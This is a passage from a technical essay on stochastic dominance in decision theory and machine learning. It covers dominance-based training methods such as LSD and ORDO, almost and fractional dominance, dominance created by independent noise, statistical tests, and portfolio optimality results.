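| 0 to 0.5 | θ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.2 | θ from 1.43 to 1.72 | 1.43 | 1.72 |
| 2 to 3 | θ = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 3 | all | 1 | 2 |

Choosing the interval therefore amounts to choosing an attitude to risk. Low thresholds lead to the cautious model and high thresholds lead to the model with the highest mean, much as a low or high level of CVaR would. The widest interval in the table comes closest to second-order dominance itself, and it does not determine which model to choose.

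Tolerance can have the same effect as a wide interval. Over the range from 0 to 0.5, the smallest lead of θ = 1 over θ = 2 at any threshold is about 0.064. With ε = 0.1, every model in the family also passes on this range.

By contrast, the equally weighted average of F2 over the thresholds from 0 to 3 keeps falling as θ rises from 1 to 2, so gradient descent reaches θ = 2 from any start. The weights are arbitrary, but they are stated explicitly, and two people who begin from different starts get the same model.

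### The experiments

Cen and colleagues first trained image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared LSD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) over 30 random seeds. The loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct answer. The last row gives the average absolute distance of the loss from the median.

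| Test result | MNIST, LSD | MNIST, SGD | CIFAR-10, LSD | CIFAR-10, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.16% | 99.17% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Average loss | 0.0283 | 0.0289 | 0.293 | 0.339 |
| Deviation of loss | 0.0286 | 0.0293 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Accuracy was practically the same, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 was about 14% lower with LSD. This is a little surprising, since SGD minimises average loss. One possible explanation is that LSD ignores examples the network already classifies confidently, and so makes it less overconfident on new images, but the experiment doesn't test this.

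The CIFAR-10 figures do allow two of the comparisons that second-order dominance requires. The average loss over the worse half of the examples is the overall average plus the deviation, which gives 0.585 for LSD and 0.676 for SGD. LSD is therefore ahead on CVaR at levels ½ and 1, and the SGD model can't dominate it on these averages. But the LSD model may not dominate the SGD model either, since its worst 1% of losses could be larger. (The MNIST figures must be slightly off. For a loss that is never negative, the average distance from the median can't exceed the average loss, and here it does.)

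Cen and colleagues also report the worst-case loss when each example's weight in the data can rise or fall by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.322 for LSD and 0.373 for SGD. They calculated it as the average loss plus a tenth of the deviation, so it isn't a separate test of robustness. This formula weights the worse half of the examples by 1.1 and the better half by 0.9, which makes it a spectral risk measure. A model that dominates another would therefore have a worst-case loss at least as low, but a lower worst-case loss doesn't imply dominance.

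The second experiment tests dominance more directly. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and each move may go in a random direction. Reaching the goal earns +1 and falling earns −1, both discounted by the time taken. The short route runs along the edge, and a detour is safer. Cen and colleagues tuned the chance of a random move and the discount so that both routes had similar expected rewards. The LSD policy had an expected return of 0.484, compared with 0.479 for a policy trained by REINFORCE, and its F2 curve was consistently lower.

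LSD found a policy that second-order dominates the risk-neutral one, as far as the estimated curves show. But the tuning made this an easy case, because the two routes had the same mean. A risk-neutral learner is indifferent between such routes, and any strictly concave utility would have favoured the safer one. A detour with a clearly lower mean would have been harder, because it couldn't dominate the short route and LSD's choice would have depended on the interval and the starting policy.

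For the portfolio test, Cen and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed returns for 100 stocks. Maximising the mean alone gave an expected return of 0.501 with a variance of 7.496. Maximising the mean minus the variance, with a weight of 1 on the variance, gave an expected return of 0.128 with a variance of 0.059. They judged portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns, and concluded that LSD reached a reasonable compromise without an ad hoc risk penalty to tune.

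The Sharpe ratio can't support a conclusion about dominance. With equal chances for each payoff, a lottery that pays 1 or 1.2 has a ratio of 11, while one that pays 1.2 or 3 has a ratio of about 2.3, even though the second never pays less than the first. LSD also still needs tuning, because a and b play the same role as the risk penalty. The paper gives no values of a and b for any of its experiments, so readers can't tell which attitude to risk the results reflect.

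### Choosing actions by dominance

An earlier method, from *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2020), applied dominance to single actions instead of whole models. It estimated the distribution of future reward after each action and chose between actions by second-order dominance. When the list of actions is short, the method only has to compare these distributions, so it doesn't need to differentiate the dominance order.

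The curves have to be accurate, and most of the work went into making them so. When two actions have the same mean reward, one can dominate the other only if its average squared reward is no higher, so an estimator that gets the mean right but the spread wrong gives wrong comparisons. Martin and colleagues represented each distribution by a set of sampled values, called particles. Training moves the particles to reduce the mismatch between the predicted reward from now on and the next reward plus the discounted prediction after it. Cen and colleagues object that comparing actions this way takes extra computation and doesn't yield an explicit policy.

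Improving a policy action by action should work, because the result that better actions make a better policy holds for second-order dominance as well as for means. Suppose that in some states a new action followed by the old policy dominates the old action. Adding the reward collected so far to both outcomes preserves dominance, and so does averaging over the states the agent might be in. Over a finite number of steps, one can therefore switch to the new actions one step at a time, and each switch produces a distribution of total reward that dominates the previous one.

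A rule that switches only to dominating actions can stop at a dominated policy. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two states. The first offers S or R and the second offers R or a sure 4.50, and the current policy takes S in the first and R in the second. Neither state has an action that dominates the current one, so the rule makes no change. Yet switching in both states gives an equal chance of R or a sure 4.50, which strictly dominates the current equal chance of R or a sure 4. This can't happen with expected reward, because if no single change of action raises it, no combination of changes does.

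### ORDO and several rewards

Kaya and colleagues extended the moving-reference idea to policies with several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy saved. Their algorithm, Orthant Dominance Policy Optimization (ORDO), uses the current policy as the reference and minimises the largest gap between integrated distribution functions. Under regularity assumptions, ORDO reaches a policy that no other in its class improves on by more than ε.

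With several rewards there are several ways to define dominance. ORDO uses lower-orthant dominance. For two rewards, the first-order version compares the probability that both fall at or below their thresholds, and the second-order version compares

E[max(η₁ − X₁, 0) · max(η₂ − X₂, 0)].

*Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) traces the second-order version of multivariate stochastic dominance to work by O'Brien and Scarsini in 1991, and notes that it is the same as ordinary second-order dominance when there is only one reward.

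The product gives heavy weight to simultaneous failures. Suppose one policy delivers both goods or neither, with equal chance, and another always delivers exactly one, chosen by a coin toss. At thresholds of 1 for each good, the expected product is ½ for the first policy and 0 for the second. The second policy dominates the first in the lower-orthant sense, at both orders. But someone who has no use for either good without the other, as with a lock and its key, would choose the first. This person is not in the class whose agreement lower-orthant dominance requires.

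Products of shortfalls also shrink quickly as rewards are added, so a value of ε that makes the ε-test strict for one reward may rule out nothing for three. If three independent rewards each have an average shortfall of 0.1 at some set of thresholds, the product averages 0.001. A policy with these shortfalls passes with ε = 0.001 however good its rivals are, as long as the range includes those thresholds.

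### Is it enough not to be dominated?

Non-dominance rules out options that everyone in the class would regret choosing, but sometimes few options are like this. For distributions drawn at random over 100 outcomes, as in Fried's calculation, a given alternative has a 1 in 100 chance of first-order dominating a given option. With ten alternatives, the option is non-dominated at least 90% of the time, so even a badly chosen option would usually pass.

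Passing means even less for a model trained from random parameters. LSD guarantees an improvement on the initial model, but nobody would want to use that model, and when several non-dominated models are within reach, the random initial values affect which one the search finds. The policy already in use is a much better starting point. If it is dominated by a clear margin, a successful search finds a policy that everyone in the class prefers. If LSD leaves it in place, the result is still informative when the inner search is reliable and F2(a) is well above ε, because any remaining change would then either be small at some threshold or make someone in the class worse off.

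Another option is to return all the non-dominated policies and let a person choose. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) does this for tasks with several rewards when the user's utility function is unknown during training, using first-order dominance to decide which policies to keep. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) reports that the resulting set contains every policy that is optimal for risk-averse users, but only under an implicit assumption that the rewards are independent. Training a set of policies also takes more computation than training one.

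In the normal family, such a set would contain every θ from 1 to 2, so the filter would remove nothing. But the person choosing could see that going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 doubles both the mean and the expected shortfall below zero (from 0.083 to 0.167). LSD run over thresholds from 0 to 3 would have returned its starting θ.

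## The case for a weaker order that ranks more pairs

Suppose someone can choose between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 0.99 with probability 0.01 and a million otherwise. Nearly everyone would take the lottery. But its worst outcome is 0.01 below the sure payment, so it does not dominate that payment at any order, and a method that discards only dominated options has to keep both.

The disagreement comes from people with utilities such as u(x) = min(x, 1), who gain no utility from money above 1. For them the lottery has an expected utility of 0.9999, against 1 for the sure payment. Leshno and Levy discuss a similar pair, with 0 in place of 0.99, in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (2002), and argue for an order that leaves such people out.

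### Almost first-order dominance

Leshno and Levy measure how badly dominance fails by area. X almost dominates Y with tolerance ε if the area where F_X lies above F_Y is at most a share ε of the whole area between the curves:

∫ max(F_X(x) − F_Y(x), 0) dx ≤ ε ∫ |F_X(x) − F_Y(x)| dx.

For the lottery, F_X is higher by 0.01 between 0.99 and 1, an area of 0.0001. Between 1 and a million it is lower by 0.99, an area of about 990,000. The violation is one part in ten billion, so the lottery almost dominates the sure payment at any tolerance above that. If the lottery's lower payoff were 0 instead of 0.99, the violation would be one part in a hundred million.

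The integral on the left is L(X, Y), the sum of quantile gaps at the levels where Y is ahead, and the one on the right is the Wasserstein-1 distance W. The difference between L(Y, X) and L(X, Y) is the difference in means, so the smallest tolerance that works is

r(X, Y) = L(X, Y)/W = ½ − (E[X] − E[Y])/(2W).

*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls this number the minimum violation ratio. It is zero exactly when X dominates Y in the first order, and at most ½ exactly when X has at least as high a mean. Suppose R pays 0 or 10 with equal chance and S pays a sure 4. The area counting against R is 2 and the area in its favour is 3, so the ratio is 2/5 and R almost dominates S once the tolerance ε reaches 0.4. R and M (a sure 5) have equal means, so they stay unranked at every tolerance below ½. Raising ε adds rankings, but the order becomes complete only at ½, where it just compares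 means, which are a scalar objective.

### Who is left out

Leshno and Levy prove that X almost dominates Y exactly when everyone in a certain class finds X at least as good. The class contains each non-decreasing u whose steepest slope is at most (1 − ε)/ε times its shallowest. To see why, let m and M be the shallowest and steepest slopes. The difference in expected utility is the integral of u′ times F_Y − F_X, so it is at least

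m · L(Y, X) − M · L(X, Y).

A person whose utility is steep exactly where X is behind, and shallow elsewhere, attains this minimum. So everyone in the class agrees if and only if (1 − ε)/ε is at most L(Y, X)/L(X, Y), which is the area condition again.

Almost first-order dominance with a fixed tolerance ε below ½ is still a partial order. The tolerance determines a class of people, and X dominates Y when everyone in that class prefers X to Y. This relation is transitive because if they all prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they all prefer X to Z.

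The word "most" in Leshno and Levy's title is more doubtful. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a utility function's slope to vary by a factor of up to 99. But the slopes of √x and log x grow without bound near 0, so if payments can be as low as 0, every positive tolerance excludes both. These are standard utilities for moderately cautious people, and the person with √x prefers S to R. A tolerance of 0.4 ranks R above S by excluding that person and everyone else whose utility function's slope varies by more than a factor of 1.5.

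In the family of normal distributions with mean and standard deviation both equal to θ, the quantile gap between two members is (θ₂ − θ₁)(1 + z), so the violation ratio of the higher θ over the lower is about 0.071 for every pair. A tolerance below 0.071 therefore leaves every θ from 1 to 2 non-dominated. With a tolerance just above 0.071, θ = 2 almost dominates all the others, and the choice is the same as maximising the mean.

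Almost dominance is more convincing when the violation is so small that the exact tolerance hardly matters. When a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is compared with one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1, the violation ratio is below 10⁻²⁵.

Leshno and Levy apply the idea to a debate over whether long-term investors should hold more stocks. In each period of their example, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% otherwise, while bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% otherwise. Stocks never dominate, because a run of bad periods is always possible, but the violation ratio falls from 0.057 over one period to 0.006 over two. Leshno and Levy's table has 0.095 and 0.063, which these returns don't reproduce, but its ratio also declines, to about 5 in 10 million after 50 periods. A person with a power utility who prefers bonds for one period also prefers them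 for fifty, so the falling ratio doesn't change that person's choice. Leshno and Levy acknowledge this and treat such preferences as extreme, while conceding that the label is "rather subjective".

They also leave ε to judgement, but suggest a way to measure it. One could offer people a pair of lotteries that dominance doesn't rank, raise the better lottery's top prize until 95% choose it, and compute the violation ratio at that point.

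### A corrected second-order version

Leshno and Levy also defined almost second-order dominance, but their theorem about it turned out to be false. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013) gave a counterexample in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*. The first lottery pays 2 with probability ¾ and 5 otherwise, and the second pays 1 with probability ¼ and 3 otherwise. Under the 2002 definition, the first almost dominates the second at a tolerance of 0.2. The theorem would then require everyone with a non-decreasing concave utility whose second derivative varies by at most a factor of 4 to agree with that ranking. Tzeng and colleagues constructed a utility function that meets these conditions but ranks the second lottery higher.

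The original definition mistakenly measured the violation by areas between the F curves, although second-order dominance depends on F2. The corrected definition uses the area between the F2 curves and requires the dominant distribution's mean to be at least as high as the other's. Under this definition, the violating share in the counterexample is 3/8, so a tolerance of 0.2 no longer ranks the pair. The corrected condition matches the intended class of utilities, so it is transitive if the tolerance and the range of outcomes are both fixed.

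That proviso matters because the range affects whether two lotteries are ranked. If outcomes can run from 0 to 10, R's violation against S is 8/9 of the area between the F2 curves, and S fails the condition on the mean. No tolerance up to ½ ranks them, even though R almost dominates S in the first order at 0.4. If the range extends to 20, S's F2 curve stays 1 above R's from 10 onwards, so R's violating share falls to 8/19 and R almost dominates S at a tolerance of 0.43. The choice is the same, since neither lottery pays more than 10, but the wider range excludes more people because the limit on the second derivative now has to hold up to 20.

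*Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a further variant, which can exclude extremely risk-averse people whom earlier versions kept.

### Orders between the first and the second

Almost first-order dominance limits how much the slope of u can vary in either direction. Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, limit only how much it can rise. They have in mind people who are mostly risk-averse but would take some gambles, for instance to reach a target. For a number γ between 0 and 1, their class contains the non-decreasing utilities with

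γu′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x ≤ y.

With γ = 0, the order requires agreement among everyone who prefers more to less, and with γ = 1, only among those who also do not seek risk. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, give the matching condition on distributions. X dominates Y when, up to every threshold η, the area where F_X is above F_Y is at most γ times the area where F_X is below F_Y.

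The curve for a sure payment c between 5 and 10 lies below R's curve up to c, with an area of c/2 between them, and above it from c to 10, with an area of (10 − c)/2. The sure payment therefore dominates R when γ is at least (10 − c)/c, which is 1 for a sure 5, ⅔ for a sure 6 and ¼ for a sure 8. Anyone whose utility is never more than 1.5 times as steep at a higher payment as at a lower one would take the sure 6 over R.

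These orders rank more pairs than first-order dominance but no more than second-order dominance, because each class still includes every risk-averse person. S and R stay unranked. The pair with the million also stays unranked, because the lottery's violation comes at the lowest outcomes, before the lottery has gained any area to offset it. Unlike almost dominance, which can also overrule cautious people, Müller and colleagues' order overrules only reckless ones.

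Other rules fill the gap by allowing limited risk-seeking. Mao and Wang (2022), in *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, describe a rule by Huang and colleagues that puts a floor under −u″/u′, a standard measure of risk aversion. This is equivalent to requiring that e^(λX) dominate e^(λY) in the second order, and a larger λ allows more risk-seeking. The rule in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) also allows limited risk-seeking, for positive payments. All these rules are transitive because each fixes a class of utilities.

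Mao and colleagues suggest choosing among such rules by how they behave when a person faces other risks. Within a broad family, only Müller and colleagues' rule preserves every ranking both when an independent risk is added to the two options and when they are multiplied by an independent positive factor. But added risk can also create rankings under this rule. With γ = 3/8, a sure 2 does not dominate an even chance of 0 or 3, but it does if a separate coin toss adds 0 or 1 to whichever option the person chose.

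### Noise that creates dominance

Added risk can even create first-order dominance. In another of Mao and colleagues' examples, one lottery pays 1, 2 or 5 with equal chance, and a second pays 0, 3 or 4 with equal chance. Neither dominates the other. If a separate coin toss adds 0 or 2 to the payoff, the six equally likely totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 for the first lottery and 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the second, so the first dominates.

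Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove a far more general result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. If X has a higher mean than Y, then some noise Z, independent of both, makes X + Z strictly dominate Y + Z in the first order. If the means are equal and X has the lower variance, some independent noise Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z in the second order.

The reason is that noise averages the gap between the distribution functions. If Z has density f, then

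F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f(s − t) dt.

The bracket integrates to the difference in means, which is positive. If f is nearly constant over the stretch where the bracket is nonzero, the whole integral is positive too. This is difficult to achieve because the integral must be positive at every s, including far out in the tails.

For R against S, the bracket is −½ from 0 to 4 and +½ from 4 to 10. Normal noise cannot make R + Z dominate S + Z, however large its variance, because far enough to the left its density near t = 0 is many times its density near t = 4. Laplace noise avoids this problem because its density falls by the same factor with each unit of distance from the centre. With Laplace noise, R + Z dominates S + Z once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 17.2.

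With the noise added, everyone who prefers more to less and has a finite expected utility agrees on R. This is consistent with the earlier finding that cautious people prefer S, because the noise creates agreement by excluding the people who disagreed, much as a tolerance does. For u(x) = −e^(−ax), independent noise multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor, so it can't reverse anyone's preference, but it can make that factor infinite. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 17.2 does so for every a above about 0.082, which is also the value above which people with this utility prefer S to R. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz note that the required thick tails rule out exponential utilities, though they point out that many standard distributions have such tails.

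They also calculate how much noise is enough for a small gamble to dominate not gambling. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they find suitable noise with a standard deviation of $3,525, comparable to the risks people face from unemployment or house prices. This noise is 99% normal, which makes it realistic but also large. Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of only about $85.

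For any finite set of options with different means and finite moments, adding noise from a single source can make dominance rank them all, always in order of their means. The ranking is transitive because it is ordinary dominance applied to the sums of each option and the noise. It is complete because, like almost dominance at ½, it depends only on the means.

Sergiu Hart obtained complete orders by comparing gambles according to when people reject them. Under one of his orders, X is riskier than Y if everyone in a suitable class who rejects Y at every level of wealth also rejects X at every level. This order ranks gambles by the Aumann–Serrano index, the number ρ for which E[e^(−X/ρ)] = 1. The index is about $60 for the $12 or −$10 gamble and about $104 for an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. The order covers gambles with a positive mean and some chance of a loss. It ranks only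 their riskiness, so someone may well prefer the riskier gamble with the $100 prize.

### Dominance as a general rule of choice

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) independently noticed that noise can create dominance, and used this observation to defend dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. On this view, an option is irrational only if another available option stochastically dominates it.

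The rule seems far too permissive, because it would let someone save 10 lives with probability 0.51 when they could save 1,000 with probability 0.5. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total value in the world are deeply uncertain about most of it, whatever they do. Their choice adds a small amount to an enormous unknown background, which makes many options with higher expected value stochastically dominant.

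It does so much less readily when the higher expectation rests on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Compare saving one life for sure with a gamble that saves two on average, and let the background be Laplace noise, measured in lives:

| Gamble | Standard deviation needed for dominance |
|---|---|
| 4 lives with probability ½ | about 2.3 |
| 2 billion lives with probability one in a billion | about 1.8 billion |

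With a background standard deviation of a million lives, the rule requires the gamble on 4 lives and leaves the other one optional. Maximising the expected number of lives would require both. Tarsney counts this leeway as an advantage because it lets people turn down "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger offers a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

However, which gambles are compulsory depends on the size and shape of the background uncertainty. If its standard deviation rises from a million lives to 2 billion, the long shot becomes compulsory too. Neither gamble dominates when the background is normally distributed.

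Letting the background affect the ranking is also odd. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that long shots with large enough payoffs are always worth taking, and considers accepting this better than letting rankings depend on remote, unaffected events, even events in ancient Egypt. The objection applies to Tarsney's rule. If the background value became known, whatever it turned out to be, the gamble on 4 lives would no longer dominate. The rule therefore requires a person to take the gamble before learning the value but allows them to refuse it afterwards, even though they know this in advance. Tarsney accepts that it looks implausible at first that background uncertainty can affect what rationality requires, but defends the conclusion.

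Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects to leaving options unranked whenever neither dominates, calling this "absurd". Sempere would rather keep expected value and fall back on dominance where expected values fail, as they do with some infinite payoffs. This more modest role for dominance doesn't need the background noise. Tarsney's argument is also of little use to someone choosing between S and R for their own benefit, unless their other risks are large and have thick tails.

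### What samples can establish

In practice people compare samples, and a sample can't settle whether strict dominance holds in the tails. A hundred draws from the lottery with the million have a 0.37 probability of missing the payoff of 0.99, and if they do, the lottery appears to dominate the sure payment. More draws make such a miss less likely, but they could still miss an even rarer bad outcome. Separately, the largest sampled gap is biased upward, which can make a dominant option appear not to dominate.

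A statistical test tries to reject a starting hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that X dominates Y, failing to reject it may only mean there was too little data. Russell Davidson and Jean-Yves Duclos therefore start from the hypothesis that X does not dominate Y, so that rejecting it leaves only dominance. For continuous outcomes, such a test can't succeed over the whole range, because moving a tiny probability far into the left tail would destroy dominance while hardly affecting the fit to the data. They restrict the test to a range that excludes the tails, so they can conclude dominance only over that range.

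Rare outcomes affect almost dominance less, provided outcomes are bounded. If all outcomes lie between 0 and b, an unseen outcome with probability δ changes the area between the curves by at most δb. *Almost Dominance* (2023) develops inference for a coefficient that gives every tolerance at which almost dominance holds, for first and higher orders.

Eustasio del Barrio and colleagues use a different violation ratio, which squares the quantile gaps before adding them. Rotem Dror and colleagues adopted it in 2019 to compare neural networks by their scores over repeated training runs. Suppose one method scores 70, 74, 75, 77 and 79 in five runs, and another scores 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75. After sorting, the gaps are −1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The violation ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, by area and 1/34, or 0.029, with squares, so only the squared ratio is within a tolerance of 0.05. With so few runs, a single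 score can change the ratios substantially. If the 70 had been a 66, they would have been 0.31 by area and 0.43 with squares.

Squaring has a more serious drawback, because the resulting relation isn't transitive. Each of these lotteries pays one of three amounts with equal chance:

| Lottery | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| G2 | 12 | 19 | 29 |
| G3 | 11 | 21 | 28 |

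G2 differs from G1 by +2, −1 and −1, so its squared violation is 2 out of 6, or ⅓. The ratio is the same for G3 against G2 and for G1 against G3. At a tolerance of ⅓, G2 therefore almost dominates G1, G3 almost dominates G2, and G1 almost dominates G3, so none of them is best. With n equally likely outcomes, the same construction gives a cycle at a tolerance of 1/n, so a stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem in general. Measured by area, all three ratios are ½, and the lotteries, which have equal means, stay unranked at any lower tolerance. The area version is therefore the better choice for ranking more than two models.

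The area version could also close the loophole in RAD, the language-model training method that sets no ceiling on the trained model's loss. The two models that illustrated the loophole have violation ratios of 0.25 and 0.59, so a tolerance of 0.1 would reject both.

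## Which non-dominated options a utility function can reach

Maximising a strictly increasing utility always gives an option that no other available option first-order dominates. However, some non-dominated options are not best for any increasing utility. Training on different utilities, however many, can therefore miss candidates that a dominance criterion would keep.

### A lottery that no utility selects

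Suppose X pays 1 for sure, Y pays 0 or 2 with equal chance, and Z pays 0, 1 or 2 with chances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | F(0) | F(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

X has a lower F than Z at 0 and a higher F at 1, and the reverse is true for Y. So neither first-order dominates Z, and Z is non-dominated on a menu of just these three lotteries.

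Any increasing utility can be scaled so that u(0) = 0, u(2) = 1 and u(1) = t, with t between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are then t for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.2 + 0.5t for Z. The average of the first two is 0.25 + 0.5t, which is always 0.05 more than Z's. The better of X and Y has an expected utility at least as high as this average, so it always beats Z by at least 0.05. The margin is exactly 0.05 when t is ½, and approaches 0.3 as t approaches 0 or 1.

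The last row of the table shows why. Tossing a coin and taking X on heads and Y on tails gives a lottery with a lower F than Z at both points, so the mixture dominates Z even though neither X nor Y does. Fishburn studied this relation in *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* (1974), and *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (1974) covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, like these. Some mixture of a finite set of options dominates Z exactly when everyone who prefers more to less finds at least one option in the set, not necessarily the same one for each person, at least as good as Z.

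In 1985 Vijay Bawa and colleagues turned the check into a linear program. It searches for mixing weights that keep the mixture's F at or below Z's at every outcome, and maximises the total gap between the two. For Z, any weight on X from 0.4 to 0.6 satisfies the constraint.

### Mixtures account for the whole gap

An option that no mixture dominates is optimal for some utility function, at least when the menu is finite. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove this in *Dominance and Optimality* by separating two sets with a hyperplane, an approach they take from Fishburn.

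Each utility u gives a list of how much higher the expected utility of each other option is than that of Z. If X and Y are the only other options, the list is (0.5t − 0.2, 0.3 − 0.5t). Z is the single best option for u if every number on its list is negative. If this happens for no u in the class, the set of all the lists never enters the region where all coordinates are negative. The set is convex because expected utility is linear in u, so a flat surface separates it from that region. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives non-negative weights, which can be scaled to add up to 1, such that the weighted sum of every list is zero or more. Mixing the other options with these weights therefore gives at least as much expected utility as Z for every u in the class. In the example, weights of ½ and ½ give a weighted sum of 0.05 for every t.

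The argument requires the class of utilities to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two utilities in the class is also in it. The non-decreasing functions form a convex class, as do the non-decreasing concave functions. There can be infinitely many possible outcomes. If an option is uniquely best for a non-decreasing utility, it is also best for a strictly increasing one, because adding a small enough multiple of a bounded, strictly increasing function can't reverse a finite number of strict preferences.

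An option with exactly the same distribution as the coin toss between X and Y is not strictly dominated, but it is best only when t = ½, and then it ties with both. An ordinary separation theorem doesn't distinguish a mixture that strictly dominates an option from one that only matches it, so Fishburn used a stronger lemma. Cheng and Börgers (2025) write out its proof in an appendix to a later version of their paper.

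If people can randomise, the coin toss is also an option and dominates Z, so Z is no longer an undominated option that no utility in the class ranks best. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) proves a more general result for several people choosing among all lotteries over a finite set of alternatives. With one person, it implies that every undominated lottery is best for at least one utility in the class, provided the class is convex and relatively open. Openness excludes utilities on the edge of the class, such as a constant one, for which every option is best.

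Randomising can also give gradient methods a direction that improves all thresholds together. Suppose a policy picks Z most of the time but can also pick X or Y. Moving 0.1 of its probability from Z to X and Y, in equal parts, lowers F by 0.005 at both 0 and 1. A method that requires a common improving direction can use this one, whereas a policy that has to commit to a single lottery has no such direction. To mix two trained neural networks, one has to keep both and draw one at random for each run, because averaging their parameters is not the same as mixing them.

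In some menus, every non-dominated option is the best choice for some utility function, even without randomising between options. For example, if the options are normal distributions with mean and standard deviation both equal to θ, for θ from 1 to 2, each is the single best choice for some exponential utility. Training on these utilities one after another would therefore reach the whole family.

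### Splitting a stake instead of tossing a coin

X second-order dominates Z, since it has a higher mean and no risk, so Z is not an example of the gap for risk-averse people, but another lottery, H, is. M pays a sure 5, T pays 1 or 11 with equal chance, and H pays 1, 5 or 10 with chances ¼, ½ and ¼. M has a lower mean than H, and T has a larger expected shortfall at 5, so neither second-order dominates H. But a coin toss between M and T pays 1, 5 or 11 with chances ¼, ½ and ¼, which dominates H.

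Instead of tossing a coin to choose between M and T, an investor can put half the stake in each. This portfolio pays 3 or 8 and also dominates H. For a concave u, the utility of an average payment is at least the average of the utilities, so splitting the stake is always at least as good as tossing a coin. So for risk-averse investors, whenever a mixture of assets dominates an option, a portfolio of the same assets does too.

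Post (2001), in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities*, published in 2003 as *Empirical Tests for Stochastic Dominance Efficiency*, proves the general result with a minimax theorem. Let g(w, u) be the expected utility of portfolio w minus that of the portfolio being examined, under utility function u. If the examined portfolio is optimal for no u, then for every u some w makes g positive, though w may differ with u. Dominance requires a single w that makes g positive for every u. The two conditions differ only in whether one first maximises g over w or first minimises it over u. Sion's 1958 theorem allows the order to be swapped because g is concave in w and linear in u, both sets are convex, and the set of portfolio weights is closed and bounded. A portfolio that is optimal for no u is therefore dominated by some other portfolio.

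Post's test checks whether some utility function would justify the portfolio. It sorts the observed periods by the portfolio's return and assigns each period a slope of the utility function, with slopes that never increase from the worst period to the best. The portfolio passes if, for some choice of slopes, no asset has a higher slope-weighted average return than the portfolio. This is a linear program with about one variable per period, whereas an earlier test by Timo Kuosmanen needed a number of variables that grows with the square of the number of periods.

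Post applied the test to the S&P 500 index, using 894 months of returns and 25 portfolios of US stocks grouped by company size and by book value relative to market value. No single portfolio dominated the index, and neither did any mixture in Fishburn's sense. But the index failed the test when diversification was allowed, passing in only 3 of 1,000 resampled data sets.

The alternative portfolio that the program produced didn't dominate the index, because it had larger losses in some months, including October 1987. But moving a small amount of money from the index towards that portfolio does produce one that dominates the index. If no two months' index returns are tied, a small enough shift leaves the months in the same order from worst to best. The program's constraints then guarantee that the average return over the worst months is at least as high as before, however many months are counted.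 This shift is another example of the common improving direction, and concavity makes the test for a local improvement a test for a global one too. Post notes that transaction costs could still justify the index for small investors.

Post (2017) found a case closer to Z. A portfolio of small growth stocks passed a series of pairwise dominance tests, but a joint test classified it as significantly non-optimal for every risk-averse investor.

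Even with diversification, an option can be first-order non-dominated without being best for anyone, because the minimax argument needs concave utilities. Z is still such an option. No portfolio of X, Y and Z first-order dominates it, however the three payments are related. A portfolio containing X never pays 2, while Z does so a fifth of the time. A portfolio of Y and Z that pays 2 at least that often pays less than 1 at least half the time, while Z does so only 30% of the time.

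Determining whether any investor would hold a portfolio therefore requires a different test. Post (2005) called for one in *Wanted*, and Kopa and Post (2009) developed it in *A Portfolio Optimality Test Based on the First-Order Stochastic Dominance Criterion*. They concluded that no investor who prefers more to less would hold the US market portfolio, given the returns available on small-company and value stocks.

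### Is it a loss to miss Z?

Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't need Z. Cheng and Börgers prove that, if no two options are equivalent, the options that are uniquely best for some utility function form the smallest set containing a best choice for every utility function. Z is outside that set. A person who can't state a utility function doesn't need Z either if they can toss a coin to choose between X and Y, because the coin toss is more likely than Z to beat any given threshold.

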